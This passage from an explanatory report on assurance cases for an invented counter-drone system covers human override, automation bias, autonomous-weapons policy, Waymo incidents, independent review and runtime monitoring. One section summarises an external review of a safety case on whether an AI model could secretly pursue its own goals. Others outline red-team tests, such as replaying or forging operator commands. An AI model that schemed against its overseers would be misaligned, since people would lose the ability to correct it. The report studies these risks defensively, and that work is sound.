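The people of the town can't expect to read the full red-team report, because attackers could use it as instructions, but they could reasonably expect an independent reviewer with security clearance to read all of it. The owner could also publish how much access and time the team had, how many attempts it made, how many got past each safeguard, and whether the team attacked again after the repairs. This information wouldn't help an attacker much. If the owner believes that publishing even this would put the station at risk, then the station's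 defence depends partly on secrecy, and the assurance case has to include that as an assumption. The assumption would be weak, because the threat model already assumes that the organised group knows the system in detail.

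## Providing and testing human override

An operator is the last check before the counter-drone system fires, and the assurance case assumes that this person catches at least 19 of every 20 wrong shots. The owner has to define the operator's job before testing that assumption, because "human control" can mean approving every shot or only drawing a boundary on a map in advance and not supervising the system afterward.

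### Four kinds of control

| Kind of control | What the person must know | How long they have | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Whether this aircraft is hostile and whether a shot now is safe | Usually seconds | The system holds fire, and a hostile drone may get through |
| Vetoing an action | The same, and that the system is about to fire | Whatever is left before the shot | The system fires |
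| Stopping the whole system | That something is wrong, though not necessarily what | Seconds to hours, depending on how fast harm builds up | The system carries on and may repeat its mistake |
| Setting limits in advance | What traffic, weather and people to expect, and how the system behaves among them | Days or weeks | The old limits stay in force, even if a fair has opened on the empty field |

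If the operator can't decide, a system that needs approval to fire won't shoot, but one that fires unless vetoed will. The two arrangements work much the same while the operator is alert and certain.

There may be too little time for some kinds of human control. Suppose the system detects a drone two kilometres away, flying at 20 metres a second, and can shoot it down over empty ground only until it is 800 metres away. The drone takes 60 seconds to get that close. If the sensors need 20 of those seconds and the weapon needs ten to aim, the operator has 30 seconds to decide. At 40 metres a second, the drone takes only 30 seconds, which leaves the operator no time. For drones this fast, the owner can only set limits in advance or accept that the system will hold fire.

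### What a veto would have to achieve

Suppose the owner saves money by leaving out the second sensor and relying on the operator to veto mistakes. The first sensor raises about 50 false alarms a year. An operator who vetoes 90% of them still allows 5 false engagements a year, or 50 in ten years, when the limit for that period is one. To meet the limit, the operator would have to veto 99.8% of false alarms, missing at most one in 500. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 1,500 correct vetoes in a row, or 30 years of false alarms.

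An operator could reach 100% by vetoing everything, so the owner also has to measure mistaken vetoes. If the operator vetoes one in ten of the 19 real alarms a year, about two more hostile aircraft get through.

With the second sensor, only about two false alarms a year reach the operator, so catching 95% of them is enough. But about 18 real alarms also reach the operator, so nine out of ten requests to fire are now correct, and the operator may get used to approving them.

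Experiments on visual search suggest that an operator will miss a larger share of wrong shots when wrong shots are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. An operator who missed 16% of wrong shots would let about three through in ten years. Trained operators may do better than volunteers, but the owner shouldn't take the operator's error rate from an exercise in which half the alarms were false.

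### The Patriot shootings and trust in automation

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired. A British military inquiry found that the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working, and that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about the surrounding air traffic.

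On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the software had mistaken for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. A person was in charge throughout, but didn't realise that the order to ready the launchers would also release the weapon.

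The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also found that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in this war the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties and faced nine ballistic missiles. Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The same rate at the power station would mean firing on about five harmless aircraft in ten years. (The comparison is rough, because many of the sorties never came near a battery.)

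Laboratory experiments have produced similar mistakes with less at stake. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Both groups had accurate gauges from which they could have detected the event.

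Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide volunteers to a room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, they report that all 26 volunteers followed the robot, although half had just watched it lose its way. Some may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger, so this is weaker evidence about people who know the danger is real.

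Operators can also trust a system too little. If 50 of 69 alarms are false, an operator may start vetoing them by habit after a year, and would then probably veto the alarm for a real attack too.

### When the display deceives everyone

One defeater already recorded in the assurance case is that the software usually draws the operator's screen from the same data it used to classify the target. If an attacker makes a helicopter's radar track resemble a drone's and the camera is dazzled, the system reports "hostile" and the operator sees a drone-like track beside a white blur. Even a careful operator who follows every instruction could then approve firing on the helicopter.

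Suppose half of the second sensor's two mistakes a year produce a picture that would convince any operator, and the operator misses one in 20 of the rest. The system then fires on 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 harmless aircraft a year, more than ten times the limit. Better operator training would reduce only the 0.05.

Screen design can cause the same problem without an attacker. A red symbol marked "hostile" does not show that the classifier scored that label only slightly higher than "helicopter". Displaying the confidence score helps the operator notice such uncertainty, but a good deception may also raise the score. The operator needs another source of information, such as a separate camera or a direct line to air traffic control, and enough time to use it.

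### What an override needs

The assurance case for the power station should therefore show that:

- the operator has a source of information that an attacker would have to fool separately;
- even a slow operator on a busy night has enough time to decide before the last safe moment for a shot;
- the screen shows what the system is about to do, when it will do it, and what will happen if nobody responds;
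- the stop control uses different wiring and software from the parts it has to stop, a separation that an automatic runtime monitor needs too;
- the system responds in a known way to silence, a late answer or a broken link;
- only people with the right authority can send commands, and the system records each one;
- operators have permission to veto when in doubt, and know where their legal responsibility begins.

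### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy on autonomous weapons is less specific. The main rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

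The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them, so a person doesn't have to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing where and when to activate the weapon. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, it has to end the engagement or request operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off.

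Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they target only objects and defend a staffed installation against attacks that are urgent or large enough to overwhelm it. A military version of the power station's system might qualify. It would still need testing and a legal review, but not the three officials' approval.

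To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must let people intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A system arguably doesn't meet this definition when it fires at drones that are too fast to give the operator time to intervene. An owner who relies on the exemption should have to show how many seconds the operator gets.

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, even if software found and ranked them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the targeting software should itself count as a weapon system. This seems right for assurance purposes, because a person who picks from a list of ten targets makes a choice but can't notice that a building belongs on a different list and spare it.

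At a Senate hearing in May 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the directive "absolutely needs updating", as Military Times reported. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revision, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to the policy.

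The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people's ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. Corrective action could include fixing the software after a wrong shot, so this is weaker than requiring a veto. The memorandum also says that no company or adversary may be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is partly a dispute about who may hold an override. A manufacturer's remote off switch could stop a faulty weapon, but anyone who stole the manufacturer's credentials could also use it.

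### From approving to monitoring

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine's chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. In the terms used here, the move to monitoring would replace human approval with a veto, or with a stop button if events move too fast for a veto.

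The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. A Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the statement doesn't contradict a chapter about the future. But the students in the cockpit experiment monitored badly, and the faster pace predicted in the doctrine would give people less time to monitor.

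The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed more specific rules in June, in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene or end an engagement, and would need a fail-safe route to manual control. They would also have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses.

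These rules are closer to something engineers can test. The near-miss records could be especially useful because a wrong shot that an operator stopped is rare evidence of how well vetoes work. The proposal still doesn't state how much time or information is adequate. Manual control may also be of little use if the operator has never aimed the weapon by hand.

### The demand for meaningful human control

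Campaigners want a stronger standard than appropriate judgment. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The coalition's *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility and accountability depend on such control, and that users can't have it without a functional understanding of the system.

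"Appropriate" human judgment can mean less judgment as events move faster, whereas "meaningful" suggests a minimum below which nobody should use the weapon. A tester can't use either word to determine when a system has failed. An assurance case can replace both with a claim such as "an operator who sees a misidentified helicopter stops the shot at least 19 times in 20, in the conditions of an ordinary night shift." People could then argue about whether 19 in 20 is enough.

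The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a UN expert group's draft, uses a compromise phrase between governments, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN committee. But Turkey recorded its view at the UN that references to such judgement and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control in every phase of use. Governments therefore agree on the wording but still have some disagreement about what a weapon's designers would have to provide.

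The Geneva talks that ended on 21 November did not settle this. Countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 parties to the treaty must agree, so any of them can block a stronger text.

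The Red Cross's proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people relies less on the operator. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) also recommends that other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature. These limits are set in advance, so they still work when nobody has time to veto an attack.

### Drivers, remote workers and police officers

Some automated cars ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator who were under no time pressure and had nothing else to do took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 70 miles per hour, the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres in that time. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives drivers at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop by itself, which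 would have been too short for that driver. The car therefore needs a fallback that works when nobody takes over. In a driverless taxi, the passenger may be asleep or twelve years old, and can reasonably be expected at most to press a button asking the car to pull over.

Driverless taxis can also ask a remote worker for help. In a common arrangement, the worker answers a question or suggests a route, and the car still does the driving. The worker needs to see the scene clearly and know how the car will act on the answer. In the school bus case in Austin, the car passed the bus because a worker wrongly answered "No" to a single question.

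On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had passed through more than 7,000 of them that day. However, the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were late.

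Some invented figures show how quickly a backlog can form. Ten workers who take 30 seconds per request can answer 1,200 an hour. If requests rise to 2,000 an hour, 800 cars are waiting after the first hour, and the next car to send a request will wait 40 minutes. A test with one car and one request wouldn't reveal the backlog. The same power cut caused all the cars' requests, so they weren't independent.

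At a congressional hearing in January, Representative Lori Trahan referred to the blackout and asked for more data on unexpected stoppages and how they affect first responders (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Such data would help reviewers judge the fallback, because crash reports may not include a stationary car that held up a fire engine for ten minutes.

Police and firefighters also need to give cars commands. A California law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to staff an emergency telephone line and, within two minutes of an official message, to direct their cars to leave or avoid an area. An officer in the road may be able to signal only by hand. Robbers could easily stop a car that obeys every hand signal, but if the car checks with a remote worker first, the officer may have to wait in the same queue as everyone else. It seems reasonable for cars to stop on weak evidence of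 authority when stopping is safe, and to require stronger evidence before driving through a barrier or leaving an area.

### Testing the person and the link

If the operator knows that a false alarm is coming, an exercise mostly tests whether the veto button works. Testers should add staged alarms to ordinary shifts without warning and keep the weapon locked. The tests should include the hours after midnight, several aircraft at once, and distractions such as a ringing telephone. Most of the staged alarms should represent real threats, as most alarms would in service. Testers should record vetoes of real threats as well as failures to veto false alarms, and the slowest response times as well as the average.

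Testers should also report results for each operator. Suppose one of six operators fails to stop one wrong shot in five, and the others each fail to stop one in 50. The average is one in 20, the most the case allows. But an attacker who learned the rota could wait for the weakest operator's shift, when the failure rate would be four times the average.

Testers should cut the operator's link before an alarm, while the operator is deciding, and just after the operator sends a veto. They should also delay the link's messages, because a veto that arrives after the shot is useless. Someone who jams the link can make the system fire against the operator's wishes if silence counts as consent, or disarm it if a lost link counts as a veto. Treating a lost link as a veto is probably better beside a town, provided that the barriers and alarm protect the station without the weapon.

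A red team should then try to forge commands. It could record a genuine "hold fire" message and replay it the next day. The replay should fail if each message carries a number that the system accepts only once. The team should also try to give an approval with a stolen password and to change the map of permitted firing directions.

Finally, testers should use the stop control at every stage of an operation, because stopping can be dangerous. Switching off a laser is harmless before it fires, but switching it off partway through firing may leave a damaged drone drifting towards houses. Cutting power to an interceptor drone in flight drops it on whatever is below. The operator may therefore need separate commands for "start nothing new", "break off and land in an empty field" and "cut the power now", with labels that a tired person can tell apart.

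## Approving the system, watching it in use and withdrawing approval

The owner of the power station now has an argument, test results and a red-team report, and paid for nearly all of them. Before anyone approves the counter-drone system, a reviewer with nothing to gain from approval should try to show that it isn't safe.

### How a reviewer attacks the case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published safety case for the claim that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. Although the subject is very different from drones, most of the review method also applies to them.

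The reviewers checked the claim's scope early. The company hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition, and theirs included losses above $1 billion. The claim also covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by a company of about 185,000 people. At the power station, a reviewer might ask whether a shot that misses a helicopter counts as firing on it, and whether version 4.1 is the version installed.

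Next, a reviewer should trace the evidence to the claims. DeepMind supported one claim, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, with "threat modelling and examples". When the reviewers looked these up, they found a short paragraph with an analogy. They also found a counterexample, the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. (Their other counterexample, a trading firm's loss of $460 million, falls short of their own definition of severe harm.)

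Two reviewers searched for missing defeaters by each going through one branch of the argument step by step, then criticising the other's work. The team recommends that reviewers work out how harm could arise before they read the developer's list, because the list would narrow their thinking. The team also wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments against approval. A counter-case for the power station might be that the operator adds no protection because the screen shows whatever misled the sensors.

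The team did not rerun DeepMind's tests, although the company had published them. For a weapon, the reviewer should repeat at least the tests that the result depends on most, using aircraft the reviewer chooses. At the power station, these are the trials of the second sensor and the operator.

Reviewers will disagree, and the report should record who disagreed, why, and what evidence would change their minds. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 AI-written defeaters. For a car's cruise control, the experts gave a defeater's reasoning the same rating 56% of the time, about as often as they would by chance given how often each gave the top mark. If experts differ this much, a single average score hides disagreement that the person approving the system needs to know about.

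The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps with about four person-months of work. It leaves open whether closing those gaps would prevent harm, and some of the missing information may exist inside the company.

### Help from AI reviewers

An assurance case can run to hundreds of pages, so reviewers have good reason to want help. *LLMs as Judges* reports experiments in which four language models produced 960 reviews of four assurance cases. Some of the reviews were useful. For example, one model identified a lack of evidence for the claim that an infusion pump wouldn't give a patient an overdose. But all four models sometimes produced made-up details, and their ratings agreed about as often as they would by chance. Much better models have since replaced these four, so the error rates are out of date.

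Agreement among AI reviewers would still be weak evidence if they all made the same mistakes. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software flaws in which more than 80 AI agents endorsed a supposed flaw, but a single test showed that it didn't exist. In another case, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw, and a person overruled them.

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) surveyed 14 works and concluded that none had shown the tools to be effective. Several had asked models to reproduce published examples, which may have been in the training data. The paper also points out that supervising a machine's review is a different task from reviewing, and that nobody knows how well people do it. Better models don't settle that question, and people may check less carefully once a model is usually right. It seems sensible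 for human reviewers to list defeaters themselves before asking an AI what they missed.

### The Nimrod safety case

Appointing an independent adviser does not guarantee a sound safety case. When RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, it had a safety case written by BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the judge Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

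Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the Nimrod that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The safety case was the best opportunity to find this danger, but the people working on it widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the judge's conclusion that the task became essentially a "tick-box" exercise.

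Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that officials signed off the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks, including the one that later proved fatal, were still open or poorly controlled. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing the case, and very few knew that it existed. Anyone who already believes an aircraft is safe will tend to treat an unresolved risk as unfinished paperwork instead of a reason to stop flying. The Nimrod's 30-year record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked, because the aircraft had aged and the RAF had been using the fleet more heavily since the late 1990s.

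Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process instead of the substance. A former railway inspector had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash much the same about railway safety cases, saying that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave also warned that a diagram with "the system is safe" at the top can become self-fulfilling, because its writers work towards that answer.

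Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). A new name would probably have mattered less than his proposal to bring the work in-house and involve the people who use the equipment. A reviewer at the power station could ask the writers which parts of the design they changed because of their own analysis. If they changed nothing, they were probably justifying a design they had already settled on.

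### Whether safety cases reduce harm

The Nimrod accident shows that a bad safety case can leave a fatal hazard in place, but it can't show whether safety cases help on balance, because inquiries don't examine the accidents that safety cases prevent. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

The favourable evidence is no stronger. The fall in British offshore accidents coincided with other new safety rules, and Sujan and colleagues found no better evidence in the six industries they reviewed.

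Disasters are also too rare to show quickly whether safety cases prevent them. Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average, and safety cases cut that rate in half. We would then expect 1.5 disasters over the next 30 years instead of three. But even if safety cases did nothing, the chance of seeing one or none in 30 years would be e^(−3) × (1 + 3), or about 20%. Minor injuries are common enough for a change in their rate to show up sooner, but a company can reduce falls and cuts without making an explosion any less likely. A fairer test would compare similar sites that adopted safety cases in different years. Without such evidence, an owner can't treat having a safety case as a sign of a low accident rate.

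### Full, restricted and time-limited approval

Full approval would let the owner use the counter-drone system in all the conditions named in the main claim until something changed. Restricted approval might let the system fire only along one stretch of river, or only when a person approves each shot. Time-limited approval would lapse after, say, six months unless somebody renewed it.

A restriction can make the system safer immediately, whereas a time limit only reduces how long people are exposed to the risk. If the system averages one false engagement in ten years, the most it is allowed, the chance of one within six months is about 5%. But if the operator and the second sensor make the same mistakes, so that the system fires on an average of 20 harmless aircraft in ten years, the chance is 63%, and six months is far too long.

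A time limit on approval is most useful if the owner will learn something before it runs out. If nobody plans to collect new evidence, renewal is just a formality. Six months of traffic supplies about 5,000 aircraft to compare with the earlier recordings, which could reveal that the false-alarm rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, but six months is too short to establish a rate of one event in ten years.

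An operating restriction works only if somebody can tell when it applies. After a recall over flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. According to NHTSA, this remedy had reached all affected cars by 20 April 2026. But in May, the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

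### The American counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of military counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov describes these rules, among others:

- The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Approvers must use clearances and test results that another service or federal agency has already produced.
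- If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, approvers must let operators use a system temporarily or under conditions before its full documentation is ready.
- Lawyers should complete a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and any refusal needs a signed explanation.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected copy dated 5 November kept these rules but changed how legal reviews reach the Pentagon's lawyers. Officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" and report them to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

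There is a good case for approving the system quickly. If the power station has no other way to detect drones, a six-month delay lets about ten hostile drones approach unnoticed. Drones also change quickly, so a defence approved after a two-year review might be designed for models that nobody flies any more. If one service has already tested the radar, a second service adds less evidence by repeating those tests than by testing the radar in new conditions.

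Delay is a risk, and a careful reviewer takes it into account. But under the rules, as ExecutiveGov describes them, an official who refuses approval must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, while one who grants it has no such duty. Requiring the same signed explanation for approvals would remove this bias towards approval with little extra work.

Ten days may be plenty for lawyers to review a familiar type of jammer. To review a weapon that selects its own targets, they need test results for each setting, so the ten-day deadline is reasonable only if they can say that the information is incomplete without being blamed for the delay.

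Reusing evidence is the most dangerous of these shortcuts near civilians. Suppose the same counter-drone system has passed a review at a desert base, where 200 harmless aircraft fly past each year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it raises one false alarm a year there and about 50 at the power station. The rate may also differ at the power station, because the desert has few gliders and medical helicopters. Wreckage could fall on a market in the town, whereas at the base it falls on sand.

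Reviewers can still reuse much of the evidence when the system moves to a new site. The power station's reviewer could accept the bench tests of the weapon's lock, provided that the hardware and software are identical, and repeat whatever depends on local traffic, ground, weather, staff or air traffic control. The rule's effect depends heavily on whether officials treat a base and a town as "the same use". The rule is also somewhat circular, because it allows a repeat review only after someone finds a new risk, and people often find new risks by doing the review. Wide reuse also helps attackers, because a trick that works at one site will probably work at all of them.

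According to MeriTalk, Pentagon officials promised in an October letter about autonomous weapons that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Officials will decide which ones to expand based on how they perform in exercises and combat. This is a sensible response to paperwork like the Nimrod's safety case, but mistakes are harder to count in combat than destroyed targets, and it would be irresponsible to deploy a weapon in a town to find out how often it shoots at helicopters.

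### Watching the assumptions

After approval, somebody has to notice when an assumption stops being true. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose linking runtime monitors to individual claims in the assurance case. Some monitors would check assumptions, such as expected sensor readings, and others would track a confidence score with a minimum of, for example, 0.95. When a monitor detected a problem, the software would mark the claim as reopened. Engineers would then work out which claims still hold, which have failed and which are uncertain, and how much new evidence would cost. The team has built only the part for use before deployment, and the rest is still planned.

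At the power station, the argument assumes that fog is no thicker along the line of fire than at the roof sensor. To check this, a monitor could compare that sensor's readings with those from another sensor beside the river. A monitor can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down, which is one more reason to look for defeaters.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) suggests "invalidation latency" as one measure of whether accountability survives change and attack. For the power station, a practical version would be the time between an assumption failing and the system no longer relying on it. Testers could measure this by covering the river sensor without warning and timing the response.

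The owner also needs measures that reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. False engagements are too rare and come too late for this, but the owner can count how often the second sensor wrongly confirms a harmless aircraft, which should be about twice a year. If the sensor were ten times worse, it would wrongly confirm 20 a year, and the system would fire on about one harmless aircraft a year. The first false engagement would take a year on average, but the owner would see five false confirmations in about three months.

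Five sensor errors in a half-year is a reasonable warning threshold. If the sensor meets its limit, the chance of reaching that threshold is about 0.4% in any half-year and 7% over ten years. If the sensor is ten times worse, the chance is about 97% in each half-year. The threshold works only if someone investigates every sensor alarm to find out what the aircraft was. Incident reports should therefore include wrong shots that the operator stopped, and operators must be able to report their own mistakes without punishment.

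### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo's experience on freeways in 2026 shows that a claim can fail again after people think they have fixed the problem. In six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, its driverless cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An internal committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Their software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

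The new software did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

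The restriction seems justified, even though nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. Waymo had already made two rounds of corrections before the autumn incidents. As with the school buses, its overall record is weak evidence about one particular danger, here to people working on foot in a closed lane. The ban may move passengers into cars with human drivers, who have more injury crashes, but the DMV did not restrict city driving.

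The DMV could have acted sooner if it had agreed on a rule with Waymo in June, such as suspending freeway driving after one entry into an active construction zone. That rule might be too strict if the cars pass thousands of construction zones correctly. Waymo should also report how many construction zones its cars pass, because eleven incidents in six weeks don't give a failure rate without that total.

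Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no software fix yet, so the interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

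Before the cars return to freeways, the DMV wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The June software presumably passed Waymo's own tests, so the DMV should ask for tests on layouts of cones, signs and police cars that the company's engineers haven't seen.

### Changes that reopen the case

Before approval, the owner and the reviewer should agree which claims must be reviewed again after which changes. Otherwise, they will have to decide whether a change is "material" when the owner strongly wants to conclude that it isn't.

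| Change at the power station | What the owner has to do before relying on the old approval |
|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the classifier | Repeat the discrimination tests and the red team's attacks, and check whether the new mistakes fool the operator |
| A delivery company starts flying over the town | Measure the false-alarm rate on its drones |
| Builders put houses on an empty field | Redraw the map of permitted firing directions |
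| Attackers use a new trick at another site | Have the red team try it here, and revise the threat model |
| Engineers correct a spelling mistake in the log | Confirm that nothing else in the software has changed |

Some events should withdraw approval immediately, without waiting for a meeting. Three triggers for the invented system might read:

The operator locks the weapon if the second sensor wrongly confirms five harmless aircraft as hostile in a half-year, or if the system fires on a harmless aircraft. The weapon then stays locked until the reviewer has accepted an explanation and new test results. If the system is running any software, sensor settings or firing map that the reviewer has not approved, the runtime monitor locks the weapon until engineers restore the approved version. If anyone deliberately makes this system, or an identical one elsewhere, label a harmless aircraft hostile,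 a person must approve every shot until the red team has tested a repair.

A single false engagement doesn't prove that the main claim is false, since a system that meets its limit has about a 10% chance of one in any year. The first trigger locks the weapon anyway, because the owner can't tell a rare accident from a new fault until somebody investigates. The site director alone shouldn't be able to cancel any of the triggers, because the director's employer pays for every day the weapon is locked.

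Attackers could set off the triggers on purpose, as they could with any fallback, and five convincing decoys within six months would be enough to set off the first. The owner should keep the exact thresholds confidential and test every year that the barriers and the alarm protect the station while the weapon is locked.

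## Who is liable when the system harms someone

After a false engagement, the weapon at the power station stays locked until the reviewer accepts an explanation. The crew of the helicopter it hit may be in hospital and unable to work, and they can claim compensation. A regulator can also penalise the weapon's owner, and a prosecutor can charge somebody with a crime. If the helicopter was foreign, its government may complain to the government of the country where it was hit. Each of them has to prove different things about the shot.

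| Kind of liability | Who brings the case | Against whom | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for negligence | The injured person | Anyone who owed them reasonable care | That person or company took less than reasonable care, and this caused the harm |
| Compensation for a defective product | The injured person | Mainly the manufacturer | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
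| Regulatory penalty | A regulator | Usually the company with the permit | The company broke a rule or a condition of its approval, even if nobody suffered harm |
| Criminal guilt | A prosecutor | A person, or sometimes a company | The defendant did what the crime consists of, in the state of mind it requires, beyond reasonable doubt |
| State responsibility | Another state or, in some courts, the victim | A state | The act counts as the state's own and broke an international obligation |

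After one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report about the collision but faced no charge for the collision itself.

### Negligence and defective products

To win a negligence claim, the crew would have to find a careless decision, such as ignoring a test report, and show that it led to the shot, which is hard for outsiders. A defective-product claim relies on strict liability, meaning the manufacturer can be liable even if all its engineers were careful. Britain has had both kinds of claim since the Consumer Protection Act 1987. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft statement of the law that considers, among other questions, how far the Act covers AI.

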